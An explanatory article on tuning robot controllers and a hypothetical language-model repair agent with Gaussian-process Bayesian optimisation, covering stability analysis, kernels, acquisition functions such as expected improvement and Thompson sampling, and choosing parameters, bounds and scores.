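# Tuning Learned Agents with Gaussian-Process Bayesian Optimisation

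## What it means to tune a policy by trial

Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings of a system when the only way to judge a setting is to run the system. After each run, it updates a statistical model of how the result depends on the settings, usually a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), and uses that model to pick the next setting to try. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for problems where one evaluation takes minutes or hours, the settings are continuous and number fewer than 20, and the results may be somewhat noisy. Tuning an agent is often such a problem, because the agent's surroundings respond to its actions and nobody can tell how good a setting is without running the whole process.

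### Agents, policies and trials

An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it has observed. Control engineers call this a "feedback controller", and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. The parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers or choices that a search may adjust, and d is the number of parameters. A configuration is one complete setting of the parameters. A policy counts as learned if data determine any part of it, even if a designer calculated the rest. Learned policies therefore include both a simple formula with two numbers found by experiment and a neural network with millions of trained weights.

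An agent and its surroundings form a closed loop, as a thermostat and a heated room do. Each action changes the surroundings, which affects the next observation and therefore the next action. Errors can compound in this loop, so a policy that looks sensible one decision at a time may still do badly over a thousand decisions.

*Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization* (Marco, Hennig and colleagues, 2016) describes a seven-jointed robot arm that was tuned to keep a hinged pole upright by moving its hand. The policy receives four numbers: the pole's angle, the hand's position, and how fast each is changing. It multiplies each number by a gain, adds up the results (with a small correction for steady offsets), and sends the sum to the arm as an acceleration. The search set the gains indirectly, by choosing two weights, or four in a later experiment. These weights determine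 how heavily a standard design calculation, the linear-quadratic regulator, penalises each kind of error, and the calculation then produces the gains. Each trial tested one setting of the weights for two minutes of balancing, and the first 30 seconds did not count. The score was an average of squared errors and squared effort, so lower was better. After five initial trials and 20 more, the search had reduced the score from 1.12 to 0.76.

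Suppose a company runs a language-model agent that repairs software. The agent reads a bug report, opens and edits files, runs the tests, reads the output and continues until it marks the job as finished. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the next command. The policy is the model together with the program around it. The parameters might include the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word), a limit on the number of steps, how much earlier text stays in view, and which of five instruction texts opens the session. The five instruction texts have no natural order. A trial might run the agent on 200 old bugs and record the fraction for which the tests pass. This could easily take hours.

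The measured objective is the score that a trial returns. It only approximates the intended objective, which is what the people doing the tuning want. The company wants repairs that its programmers would accept, and the tests check only some of that. Robots have the same problem in a milder form. In *Automatic Gait Optimization with Gaussian Process Regression*, Lizotte, Wang and colleagues tuned the walk of a robot dog, which estimated its speed from how wide a landmark looked in its camera. They searched separately for a smooth walk, scored by how far the landmark strayed from the centre of the picture. Anyone who wanted a dog that was both fast and steady would have had to decide how to weigh speed against smoothness. Sometimes a search raises the measured objective without improving the intended one, which is known as gaming.

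### Linear stability analysis

An older way to judge a policy for a physical machine requires the machine's equations but no trials. If x is the state of the machine (positions, speeds, angles) and x' is its rate of change, then the closed loop of machine and policy follows some equation x' = f(x). An equilibrium is a state x* where f(x*) = 0, so the machine stays there if nothing disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if the machine stays nearby after a small enough push, and asymptotically stable if the machine also returns to x*.

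Linear stability analysis settles the matter by replacing f with its best straight-line approximation at x*. Let z = x − x* be the deviation. For small z, z' ≈ Az, where A is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x*. The solutions of this linear equation are built from terms that behave like e^(λt), one for each eigenvalue λ of A. A term dies out if the real part of λ is negative and grows if it is positive. Hence the rule in Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a page of course material: a linear system is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and unstable if any has a positive one. Near the equilibrium the verdict carries over to the original nonlinear system. (If the largest real part is exactly zero, the approximation decides nothing.)

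A policy enters this calculation through its slope. If the machine obeys x' = g(x, u) and the policy sets u = π(x; θ), then

A = ∂g/∂x + (∂g/∂u)(∂π/∂x),

with all the derivatives taken at the equilibrium. A designer can choose θ to make the eigenvalues negative, and for a great many machines that is how the job gets done.

The linear test guarantees stability only near the equilibrium. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, works through the one-dimensional system x' = −x + x³. The derivative of the right-hand side is −1 + 3x². At x = 0 the only eigenvalue is therefore −1, so the linear test classifies this equilibrium as stable. But the system has two more equilibria, at x = 1 and x = −1, where the derivative is +2, and beyond them the cubic term is larger than the linear one. A one-dimensional system of this kind can only approach an equilibrium or go to infinity (Tedrake, 2009),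 so every start with |x| > 1 diverges.

This equation has an exact solution, which shows how abrupt the change is. From a start x₀,

x(t)² = 1 / (1 + (1/x₀² − 1)e^(2t)).

A state that starts at 0.9 shrinks to about 0.10 by time 3. If the state starts at 1.1, the denominator reaches zero at about time 0.88 and the state becomes infinite. The region of attraction is the set of starting states that return, here the interval from −1 to 1. Tedrake confirms it with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path inside the region.

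The eigenvalue does not determine the size of that region. The system x' = −x + 100x³ also has an eigenvalue of −1 at zero, but it diverges from any start beyond 0.1. The system x' = −x − x³ has the same eigenvalue there and returns to zero from every start.

### Where the linear test runs out

Linear analysis works on any smooth neural network, because software can quickly compute the network's derivative at any point and the formula for A is the same as for a row of gains. But the result applies only to a small neighbourhood of one equilibrium, since the network's slope at x* does not limit how it curves further away. Some tasks, such as walking, have no equilibrium. For a walking robot, theorists have to linearise around the repeating cycle of the walk, and the result is just as local.

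Impacts, motor limits and delays make physical machines harder to analyse. When a foot strikes the ground, its velocity jumps, so the derivative doesn't exist at that instant. Motors saturate, which means that they have a maximum force. Suppose an unstable machine x' = x + u has the policy u = −2x and a motor whose force is limited to 1. Close to zero, the closed loop is x' = −x, with an eigenvalue of −1. At x = 1.2, the policy's output is −2.4, but the motor delivers only −1, so x keeps growing. Delays can cause instability even close to the equilibrium. If the policy acts on measurements that are τ seconds old, the loop x'(t) = −k·x(t − τ) is stable only while kτ is between 0 and π/2. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, any gain k above about 7.9 produces growing oscillations, though an analysis that ignored the delay would predict stability for every positive gain. An engineer who knows the delay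 can include it in the equations.

Engineers often lack an accurate model of the system they are tuning. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two gains on a small commercial drone whose built-in controller was proprietary. They say an accurate model would have made the best gains easy to compute, but they had no model of the built-in controller or the time delays.

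The pole-balancing arm gives the clearest evidence that this matters in practice. The linear-quadratic calculation guarantees that its gains stabilise the linear model it starts from, and this held for every configuration in the search. Some of them still drove the real arm past its limits on acceleration or position. When Marco and colleagues fitted a pole of twice the length and kept the short pole's model, the first configuration failed. The calculation was correct, but the model did not match the machine, and checking the model's eigenvalues could not have revealed the mismatch.

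Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes and uses no equations of motion, so there may be no model to analyse, not even an inaccurate one. Schoellig and colleagues list its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic" in their comparison of methods.

The framework does not apply to a language-model agent. The agent's state is a growing text, plus any files and web pages it has altered. Text changes by whole words or pieces of words, so one cannot make an arbitrarily small change and follow its growth. One can differentiate the network's output probabilities with respect to the internal numbers that represent its input, but the chain of derivatives breaks where the program draws a word and again where it passes a command to the operating system. The agent also has no equilibrium to return to after a disturbance, because finishing a task ends the run.

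People who call such agents unstable usually mean one of three faults. The agent may keep repeating the same failed command, drift from its assigned task to a related one, or produce output that the surrounding program cannot use. The analogy with an unstable control system is fair in that a small early error can grow as it passes round the feedback loop. But the analogy does not provide an eigenvalue test for stability, so one can instead run the agent many times and count the faults.

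### An unknown function, sampled at a cost

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) sets out the tuning problem in a form that fits any closed loop. The policy runs with configuration θ for one episode, and a formula chosen in advance turns the record of what it observed and did into a score. The score depends on θ through that record, and its average over repeated runs is a function J(θ). The search is for the θ with the best J. Nobody can write J down, and each trial gives only one noisy reading of it, J(θ) plus a random error. The method assumes very little, since the tuner must be able to set the parameters and measure the performance but does not need the equations of the machine or even the formula of the policy.

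A toy case shows what J can look like. A textbook page on Austria-Forum covers the system x' = x² + u with the feedback u = −kx, where the gain k is the only parameter. The eigenvalue at zero is −k, so the linear test passes every positive gain and, if anything, favours larger ones. But the closed loop has a second, unstable equilibrium at x = k, so a run that starts at x = 1 returns to zero only if k exceeds 1. Suppose the cost of a run is the integral of x² + u² over time. The cost is then infinite for every gain up to 1, falls to a minimum of about 1.93 near k = 2, and rises again as the control effort grows, to 2.16 at k = 3 and 5.4 at k = 10. The eigenvalue does not show the threshold at 1 or the best gain near 2, but a handful of runs would roughly locate both.

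Trials can also miss instability, because each one tests only the starts and disturbances that occur in it. Berkenkamp and colleagues reasonably argue that an unstable policy will normally score much lower if the trial lasts long enough. But for x' = −x + x³, a trial started at 0.5 converges to zero however long it lasts, even though starts beyond ±1 diverge.

Because each trial takes time, search methods are naturally judged by their sample efficiency, meaning how few trials they need to reach a given quality. A grid search, the obvious alternative, needs 10^d trials to test ten values for each of d parameters. For the four weights of the balancing arm, that is 10,000 two-minute trials, or about two weeks of continuous running. The search by Marco and colleagues found its best configuration after 46 iterations. A grid is infeasible for the 15 parameters of the robot dog's walk, since it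 would need 10^15 trials.

Stenger and colleagues write that Bayesian optimisation needs tens of experiments, while deep reinforcement learning needs millions of interactions. This somewhat overstates the advantage of Bayesian optimisation, because an interaction is a single time step and a two-minute trial on the arm contains 120,000 of them. The first search ran 25 trials, or three million steps, though these took only 50 minutes of machine time. Much of the saving also comes from the policy's structure rather than the search. An engineer had already reduced the problem to two numbers, and as Stenger and colleagues acknowledge, the result can never be better than that structure allows.

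The other measure in common use is simple regret, the gap between the best possible score and the score of the configuration that the search finally recommends. In the toy case, a search that settled on k = 3 would have a simple regret of about 0.23. Bad trials along the way do not count, which suits what Marco and colleagues call a "prototyping" setting, where the experiments exist only to find a good final design and a failed one can still provide useful information. For a robot that must improve while in service and must not fall, the sum of the losses over all trials is a better measure. Nobody knows the best possible score on a real machine, so researchers can compute simple regret exactly only on test problems with a known answer. Simple regret is also defined by the measured objective, so a search can reduce it to zero and still recommend a configuration that nobody wanted.

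### Origins

Stenger and colleagues trace the idea to 1964, when Harold Kushner modelled an unknown function as a random process and used the model to look for points with a good probability of improving on the best result so far. In the 1970s Jonas Močkus proposed weighing the size of the likely improvement as well as its probability. The approach became popular after 1998, when Donald Jones, Matthias Schonlau and William Welch combined this "expected improvement" with a Gaussian process in a paper on efficient global optimization. In 2007 Lizotte and colleagues tuned 15 gait parameters on a Sony AIBO robot dog and reached their best speed, 0.285 metres per second, after 120 trials and about two hours of walking. The quickest earlier method had needed nine robot-hours, though with a different robot and set-up. The first applications to continuous feedback control on real robots came in 2016,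 with the balancing arm of Marco and colleagues and the drone of Berkenkamp and colleagues. Berkenkamp and colleagues also required that no trial be dangerous. A decade later, Stenger and colleagues found 110 papers that had used the method to tune real hardware.

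## How a Gaussian process chooses the next trial

The search begins with a few trials spread over the allowed range, each of which gives a noisy score. Each round then fits a Gaussian process to all the scores so far, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every configuration. An acquisition function uses these two numbers to rate how useful a trial at each configuration would be. The next trial tests the configuration with the highest rating, and its score is added to the data. The rounds continue until the budget runs out.

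The Gaussian process acts as the surrogate, a fast model that stands in for the slow-to-evaluate objective. A computer can query it many thousands of times between two runs of a robot. The formulas below assume that lower scores are better. If higher scores are better, one flips the sign.

### The prior and the kernel

Before the first trial, we know little about the average score J(θ) except that similar settings probably give similar results. A Gaussian process expresses this belief as a multivariate normal distribution over the values of J at any finite set of configurations. A mean function and a kernel define the process. The mean function gives the expected score at each configuration before any data, and the kernel k(θ, θ') gives the covariance between the values of J at two configurations.

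Most people set the mean function to zero after rescaling the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Of the 110 hardware papers that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only three reported a mean function other than zero or a constant.

The kernel matters more. Both of the common choices depend only on a scaled distance r between the configurations:

r² = Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ'ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²

Here ℓᵢ is the lengthscale of parameter i, the distance over which the correlation fades. The squared-exponential kernel is

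k(θ, θ') = s² exp(−r²/2),

and the Matérn-5/2 kernel is

k(θ, θ') = s² (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r).

The signal variance s² determines how far J typically strays from its mean. At a distance of one lengthscale, the correlation is 0.61 under the squared-exponential kernel and 0.52 under the Matérn-5/2. At three lengthscales, it is 0.01 and 0.03. The kernels differ mainly in smoothness. Functions drawn with the squared-exponential kernel have derivatives of every order, while Matérn-5/2 functions have only the first two, so they can bend more sharply. According to Stenger and colleagues, comparisons on controller tuning have not shown either kernel to be clearly better. They recommend either one, with a separate lengthscale for each parameter. A parameter with a very long lengthscale hardly affects the score, so the fitted lengthscales can show which parameters matter.

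### From past scores to a prediction

Suppose n trials at θ₁, …, θₙ have returned the scores y₁, …, yₙ. The model takes the random errors in these scores to be independent and normal, with variance σₙ². Let K be the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the tried configurations, and let k(θ) be the column of kernel values between a new configuration θ and each of them. By the standard rule for conditioning a multivariate normal distribution, J(θ) is then normal with

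mean μ(θ) = k(θ)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

and variance σ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − k(θ)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(θ).

This updated distribution is called the posterior. Its mean is a weighted sum of the past scores, in which nearby trials usually weigh most. Its variance is the prior variance minus the amount that the trials explain. The scores y do not appear in the variance formula, so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends only on where the trials were. Far from all the trials, k(θ) is close to zero and the prediction returns to the prior, with mean 0 and variance s².

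The noise term σₙ²I stops the mean from passing exactly through every score. It also lets the model use repeated trials, because two runs of one configuration give a better estimate of J than one. The predictive variance is σ²(θ) + σₙ² for the next score, compared with σ²(θ) for J itself. Even for noise-free objectives, Frazier advises adding a small number such as 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal of K, because two trials very close together make the matrix almost impossible to invert accurately.

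Solving the linear system takes computation proportional to n³, so doubling the number of trials multiplies the computation by eight. This hardly matters for the tens or hundreds of trials that a robot can run, but it becomes an obstacle with many thousands.

A small example shows the formulas at work. A single parameter runs from 0 to 1, and the kernel is squared-exponential with lengthscale 0.2, signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01. Two trials have returned a cost of +0.5 at θ = 0.2 and −0.5 at θ = 0.8. These configurations are three lengthscales apart, so K + σₙ²I has 1.01 on its diagonal and only 0.011 off it. Solving the system gives

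μ(θ) = 0.5006 × [k(θ, 0.2) − k(θ, 0.8)].

The candidate θ = 1.0 lies one lengthscale from the good trial, with a kernel value of 0.6065, and four from the bad one, with a kernel value of 0.0003. Its mean is therefore −0.30. The two trials reduce the prior variance of 1 by 0.364, to 0.636, which gives a standard deviation of 0.80. At θ = 0.7, close to the good trial, the mean is −0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.48. At θ = 0.5 the two scores cancel, so the mean is 0, and the standard deviation is 0.89, not much less than the prior value of 1. Of these three candidates for the next trial, 0.7 has the best prediction, 0.5 is the most uncertain, and 1.0 is second on both counts.

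### Fitting the lengthscales

The example took the kernel's numbers as given. In practice the tuner must estimate the lengthscales, the signal variance and the noise variance from the same few scores. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the values under which the observed scores were most probable. It maximises

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σₙ²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term penalises a model that fits the scores badly, and the second penalises one flexible enough to fit almost anything.

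This can go badly wrong with few trials, as the two-trial example shows. With the signal and noise variances fixed, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant, −0.25/(1.01 − c) − ½ log(1.01² − c²), where c is the kernel value between the two tried configurations. This falls steadily as c increases from 0 to 1, and c rises with the lengthscale, so the most likely lengthscale is zero. A trial then gives no information about any other configuration. Every untried setting has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the acquisition function scores them all equally and the search becomes random search.

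The evidence for that absurd lengthscale of zero is extremely weak, because the two scores are only about 0.3% less probable with a lengthscale of 0.2. Even a mild prior can therefore outweigh the likelihood. Maximum a posteriori estimation adds the logarithm of a prior over the kernel's numbers to the log-likelihood before maximising. The prior might be a range of allowed values, or a log-normal or gamma distribution centred on plausible ones. In large parameter spaces, it helps to let the expected lengthscale grow with the number of parameters. Stenger and colleagues recommend this method as the default, and suggest running one configuration several times at the start to get a realistic range for the noise.

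Both methods pick a single set of numbers and treat it as certain. A fully Bayesian treatment draws many plausible sets from the posterior over those numbers and averages the predictions, which accounts for more of the uncertainty but takes more computing.

### The confidence bound

The simplest acquisition function subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the prediction. The next trial goes to the configuration with the lowest value of

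μ(θ) − β σ(θ).

This is an optimistic guess at the cost. With β = 2, J has only a 2.3% chance of being lower under the model. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, explain why the formula needs both terms. A search that always ran the most uncertain configuration would waste trials on learning the whole function, including its bad regions, while one that always ran the configuration with the best prediction would tend to get stuck in a local optimum. If the optimistic guess at a configuration is right, the search has found a good setting. If it is wrong, the trial raises the bound there and the search moves on.

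In the example, the bounds with β = 2 are −1.78 at 0.5, −1.37 at 0.7 and −1.90 at 1.0. The next trial goes to 1.0 because its bound is the lowest on the whole interval. This choice depends on β. Among the three candidates, 0.7 has the lowest bound if β is below about 0.36, and 0.5 has the lowest if β is above about 3.2.

Theory offers some guidance on β, but it is not very practical. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, with a suitable schedule for β, the average loss per trial tends to zero with high probability if J is a draw from the assumed Gaussian process. For a finite set of N configurations, their multiplier of σ in round t is the square root of 2 log(N t² π² / 6δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. (They write this multiplier as √β, but here it is β.) With 1,000 configurations and δ = 0.1, the multiplier in round 3 is 4.9, which would place the next trial at 0.5. Stenger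 and colleagues warn that the theoretical values can cause too much exploration in practice, and most users choose a fixed value instead.

### Expected improvement

Expected improvement has no β to set. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment in which one trial remains, and afterwards the tuner must keep one of the configurations already tried. If the best score so far is y_best, a trial at θ gains y_best − J(θ) when that is positive, and nothing otherwise. The average gain under the posterior is

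EI(θ) = σ(θ) [φ(z) + z Φ(z)], with z = (y_best − μ(θ)) / σ(θ),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The value rises as the predicted cost falls and also as the uncertainty grows. (The version printed in Frazier's tutorial is wrong where the mean already beats the best score, because the argument of its last Φ should be negative there.)

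For θ = 1.0, z = (−0.5 + 0.303)/0.797 = −0.247. The bracket is 0.387 − 0.247 × 0.403 = 0.288, and multiplying by σ gives an expected improvement of 0.23. The values at 0.5 and 0.7 are 0.16 and 0.15, so expected improvement also selects 1.0.

A disappointing trial can still be worth running for what it reveals about other configurations, but expected improvement doesn't count that information. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* describes the method as widely known to be "too greedy", and shows that it is far from optimal when the aim is to identify the best of a finite set of options with confidence.

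The other problem is noise. If y_best was a lucky score, the formula measures improvement against a value that may be better than any configuration's true score. A common fix is to replace y_best with the lowest posterior mean among the tried configurations. The knowledge gradient, a related acquisition function, addresses both problems by estimating how much a trial would lower the minimum of the posterior mean over the whole range. Frazier reports that it can do substantially better than expected improvement when the noise is large, though it takes more computation. The standard formula remains popular on real, noisy hardware, which Stenger and colleagues take as a sign that it may often be good enough.

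### The logarithm of expected improvement

Expected improvement can also be hard to maximise because its slope can be too small for a computer to represent. Software usually looks for the maximum by starting from several random configurations and climbing the slope from each. Suppose the model predicts that one of these configurations will be 2 units worse than the best score, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then z = −40 and the bracket in the formula is about 10⁻³⁵¹. The smallest positive number in ordinary double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the computer stores both the bracket and the slope as zero, and the search cannot move from that starting point.

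Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization*, showed that this happens over more and more of the search space as trials accumulate, especially where good scores occupy only a small region. Their remedy, LogEI, computes the logarithm directly:

log EI(θ) = log h(z) + log σ(θ), with h(z) = φ(z) + z Φ(z).

For very negative z, log h(z) is close to −z²/2 − ½ log 2π − 2 log|z|. At z = −40 this is about −808, which floating-point arithmetic handles easily, and its slope can still guide the search. Taking the logarithm does not move the maximum, so in principle LogEI and expected improvement choose the same trials, but in practice the search finds LogEI's maximum more often. On a simple bowl-shaped function of ten parameters, expected improvement stalled after about 75 trials, while LogEI kept making progress. Ament and colleagues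 found no significant difference on two harder problems, a route-planning task with 100 parameters and a machine-learning task with 103. They point out that finding a better maximum of the acquisition function helps little if the surrogate predicts badly.

The name "logEI" means different things in different tuning packages. In BoTorch and Optuna, it refers to the logarithm of expected improvement, as *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024) explains. SMAC3 uses it for expected improvement under a model fitted to the logarithm of the scores, which is a different function with a different maximum.

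### Max-value entropy search

A trial can also be valuable for revealing how good the best configuration is. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution, and earlier "entropy search" methods chose the trial that would most reduce the entropy of the best configuration's location. With d parameters, this location has d dimensions, and the calculation is slow. In *Max-value Entropy Search for Efficient Bayesian Optimization*, Wang and Jegelka (2017) instead used the entropy of the best value, J*, which is a single number regardless of how many parameters there are.

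The calculation relies on a symmetry. The amount that a score at θ would reveal about J* equals the amount that knowing J* would reveal about the score at θ. The latter is easy to approximate. If J* is the lowest cost possible, then J(θ) cannot fall below it, so the normal distribution at θ loses its tail below J*. The drop in entropy, averaged over several plausible values of J*, is the acquisition function:

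α(θ) = average over J* of [ γ φ(γ) / (2Φ(γ)) − log Φ(γ) ], with γ = (μ(θ) − J*) / σ(θ).

One can get plausible values of J* by drawing whole functions from the posterior and minimising each, or by using a quick approximation to the distribution of the minimum.

The term in brackets falls as γ rises, so with a single value of J* the rule picks the configuration whose prediction lies the fewest standard deviations above J*. Wang and Jegelka proved that this rule makes the same choice as a confidence bound with a particular β. In the example, the candidates 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 get ratings of 0.13, 0.05 and 0.17 when J* = −1.5. Among these three, the rule chooses 1.0 for any J* between about −2.9 and −0.6.

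Stenger and colleagues recommend max-value entropy search for noisy problems with few parameters, partly because it has no β to set. But the usual formula can overstate the information gained from a noisy trial. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Rectified Max-Value Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization*, observe that it measures what one would learn from seeing J(θ) itself, whereas a trial returns J(θ) plus an error. The formula depends only on γ, so a configuration with σ = 0.01 can get the same rating as one with σ = 1, even if trial noise of 0.1 would hide anything a run of the first could reveal. A corrected version did better in their experiments but is harder to calculate. The flaw makes little difference in the example, where the noise variance is 0.01 and the candidates' variances are at least 0.23.

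### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws one complete function from the posterior and runs the trial at that function's minimum. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) states that this method chooses each configuration in proportion to its probability of being the best. If only the three candidates in the example were available, it would pick 1.0 about 43% of the time, 0.7 about 40% and 0.5 about 17%.

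The randomness in Thompson sampling is useful when several trials can run at once. Five random draws will usually give five idle machines different configurations, whereas a deterministic rule applied to the same data gives them all the same one unless it is modified. Each draw is hard to minimise, however, because the sampled functions have many local optima, as Adebiyi, Do and Zhang (2024) note in *Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Rootfinding*. With more carefully chosen starting points for the minimisation, their version of Thompson sampling outperformed both expected improvement and the confidence bound.

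Thompson sampling can also waste trials on a large plateau of mediocre values. Each draw fluctuates randomly, and a large plateau has many points where a draw might fall below the true optimum. *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) constructs objectives where the search repeatedly returns to such a plateau for this reason.

### Comparing the rules

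| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Confidence bound (β = 2) | Expected improvement | Max-value entropy (J* = −1.5) | Thompson probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.89 | −1.78 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 0.7 | −0.42 | 0.48 | −1.37 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 40% |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | 0.80 | −1.90 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 43% |

The rules give the same choice here, but one more trial can make them differ. Suppose the run at 1.0 returns a cost of +0.2. The mean at 0.7 then falls from −0.42 to −0.58. This is because a smooth curve that climbs from −0.5 at 0.8 to +0.2 at 1.0 is probably already rising at 0.8, so its lowest point may lie a little to the left of 0.8. Expected improvement is now slightly higher at 0.7 (0.20) than at 0.5 (0.19), which favours 0.7. The confidence bound with β = 2 is lower at 0.5 (−1.86) than at 0.7 (−1.39), which favours 0.5.

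These differences seem to matter less than one might expect. Stenger and colleagues cite a benchmark of ten simulated controllers in which expected improvement and max-value entropy search performed about equally well on average, and the confidence bound slightly worse. They recommend LogEI for problems with many parameters and little noise, though they call such recommendations a starting point. All these rules look only one trial ahead. Planning several trials ahead would be better in principle, but Frazier judged in 2018 that the errors and extra computation of the approximate methods often outweighed the benefit.

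### What the model assumes

The standard deviations in the table are correct only if the model's assumptions hold. A standard Gaussian process uses one lengthscale for each parameter's whole range, so it assumes that J is equally smooth everywhere. This assumption often fails for policies near the edge of stability. The toy system x' = x² + u, for instance, has a cliff in its cost at a gain of 1. If the lengthscale is short enough to fit the cliff, the optimiser wastes trials on the gentle slope beyond it. A lengthscale that suits the slope smooths the cliff away. Trials that crash return no usable score and need separate treatment. The kernel also needs a meaningful distance between configurations, which five alternative instruction texts do not have.

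The model also assumes that the noise is normal, independent from trial to trial and equally large at every configuration. Pass rates on a benchmark of 200 tasks violate the last assumption. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points when the true pass rate is 50%, but only 1.5 when it is 95%. Occasional extreme scores distort the fit more than this unequal noise does, because a normal distribution makes them almost impossible and the fitted function shifts towards them. One remedy is a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, though this adds another parameter to estimate. With a deterministic simulator, tiny changes in the settings may shift the score in a way that looks like noise, but rerunning the same settings gives no new information because it returns the same score.

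Finally, the model assumes that the objective does not change during the search. Early scores count as much as late ones, even if the robot's battery has drained, its joints have worn, or a company has replaced the language model behind an agent. Repeating an early configuration near the end takes only one extra trial and can reveal such a change. If the two scores differ by much more than the noise, the system has changed and the older data no longer describe it.

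### Which configuration to keep

When the budget runs out, Stenger and colleagues recommend keeping the tried configuration with the best posterior mean rather than the one with the best score. When trials are noisy, choosing by score favours lucky configurations, and the more configurations a search tries, the luckier its best score tends to be.

Suppose the signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and two configurations are too far apart for their scores to be correlated. Lower scores are better. Configuration A ran once and scored −0.60. Configuration B ran four times and averaged −0.55. The posterior mean shrinks each average towards zero, and shrinks it more when there is less evidence. For A it is −0.60/(1 + 0.25) = −0.48. For B it is −0.55/(1 + 0.25/4) = −0.52. B is therefore the better choice, although A has the lower average. Scores from neighbouring configurations also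 count as evidence, so a good result surrounded by poor ones counts for less than one surrounded by other good results.

One could also keep the configuration with the best posterior mean anywhere in the range, tried or not, as Wang and Jegelka do when they infer an optimum at the end of a search. After the third trial in the worked example, this would mean choosing a value near 0.7, where the mean is −0.58, over the tried configuration at 0.8, where it is −0.49. But the standard deviation is 0.40 at 0.7 and only 0.10 at 0.8, because nobody has run the system at 0.7. If a trial remains, running it there would show which is better.

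## Setting up a tuning run, and the evidence from robots and machines

So far we have assumed that the parameters, their range and the score are given. In practice, someone has to choose all three before the first trial, and a bad choice can spoil the search no matter which acquisition function is used.

### Which parameters to expose

Most machines have more settings than a search can usefully vary. In *Performance-Driven Cascade Controller Tuning with Bayesian Optimization*, Khosravi, Behrunani and colleagues (2020) tuned a ball-screw drive, in which a motor turns a long screw to slide a table along a rail. The drive has three nested control loops. The outer loop compares the table's position with its target and sets a speed, the middle loop sets a current to reach that speed, and the inner loop sets the motor's voltage. They searched over three gains, one in the outer loop and two in the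 middle loop, and left the inner loop unchanged. Tuning one loop at a time can take several rounds because changing one loop alters how the others behave. Searching over all three gains together avoids those rounds.

In the pole-balancing experiment of Marco and colleagues, the search varied the weights of a design calculation instead of the gains themselves. That arm has four gains and four weights, so both approaches tune the same number of values. But a robot with 20 measured quantities and 10 motors would have 200 gains and only 30 weights, one for each measurement and each motor. Searching over weights also avoids trials of gains that would destabilise the linear model.

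A neural-network policy has far too many weights for the optimiser to tune directly. One solution is to train a second network, for example on simulated movements, to turn a short list of numbers (a latent code) into a complete movement or policy. The optimiser then varies only the code on the real robot. Stenger and colleagues found several hardware studies that use this approach. They also cite work on a walking robot that built simulation results into the kernel to cut the search from 50 parameters to 2.

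### Bounds and scales

Setting the bounds takes some knowledge of the machine. Bounds that are too wide waste trials on poor settings, and bounds that are too narrow may exclude the best one. Khosravi and colleagues restricted their search to gains that kept the drive stable.

The bounds in the arm experiment may have been too narrow. Marco and colleagues let every weight vary between 0.01 and 10, and all three searches they reported recommended settings with one weight at exactly 0.01: (0.01, 2.80), (3.25, 0.01) and (4.21, 7.47, 0.43, 0.01). When a recommendation lies on the boundary, the score may improve further beyond it, so the obvious response is to widen the range and run a few more trials.

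The scale on which a parameter is searched also matters. On a linear scale, 90% of the range from 0.01 to 10 lies above 1, so evenly spread trials rarely test small weights. The surrogate also barely distinguishes between small weights. With the lengthscale of about 2.5 that Marco and colleagues started from, it treats 0.01 and 0.1 as almost the same configuration, although one weight is ten times the other. Searching over the logarithm of a parameter gives every factor of ten an equal share of the range. This suits parameters whose ratios matter, such as gains, cost weights and learning rates, but it doesn't work for parameters that can be zero or change sign. Rescaling each parameter to run from 0 to 1, after taking any logarithms, makes it easier to choose sensible priors for the lengthscales.

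### The episode and the score

An episode should include the conditions the policy will face in use. In a tutorial example by Stenger and colleagues, a cart has to keep a pole upright while moving to the positions its user chooses. Their 30-second episode therefore includes three sudden changes of target position. A policy that balanced the pole perfectly in one place might still drop it when the cart had to move.

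Anything the score leaves out can get worse without penalty. Stenger and colleagues point out that if the score measures only energy use, the best controller has all its gains at zero, because it does nothing. One remedy is to set a limit on the tracking error, and another is to add the error to the score. Khosravi and colleagues used a weighted sum of overshoot, settling time, the largest error and the error that remained at the end. These quantities have different units, so the weights determine how much of one offsets a given amount of another. If 1 millimetre of overshoot counts the same as 0.1 seconds of settling time, the search will favour a controller that overshoots by 2 millimetres more but settles 0.3 seconds sooner. Whoever sets the weights should check that they would accept that trade.

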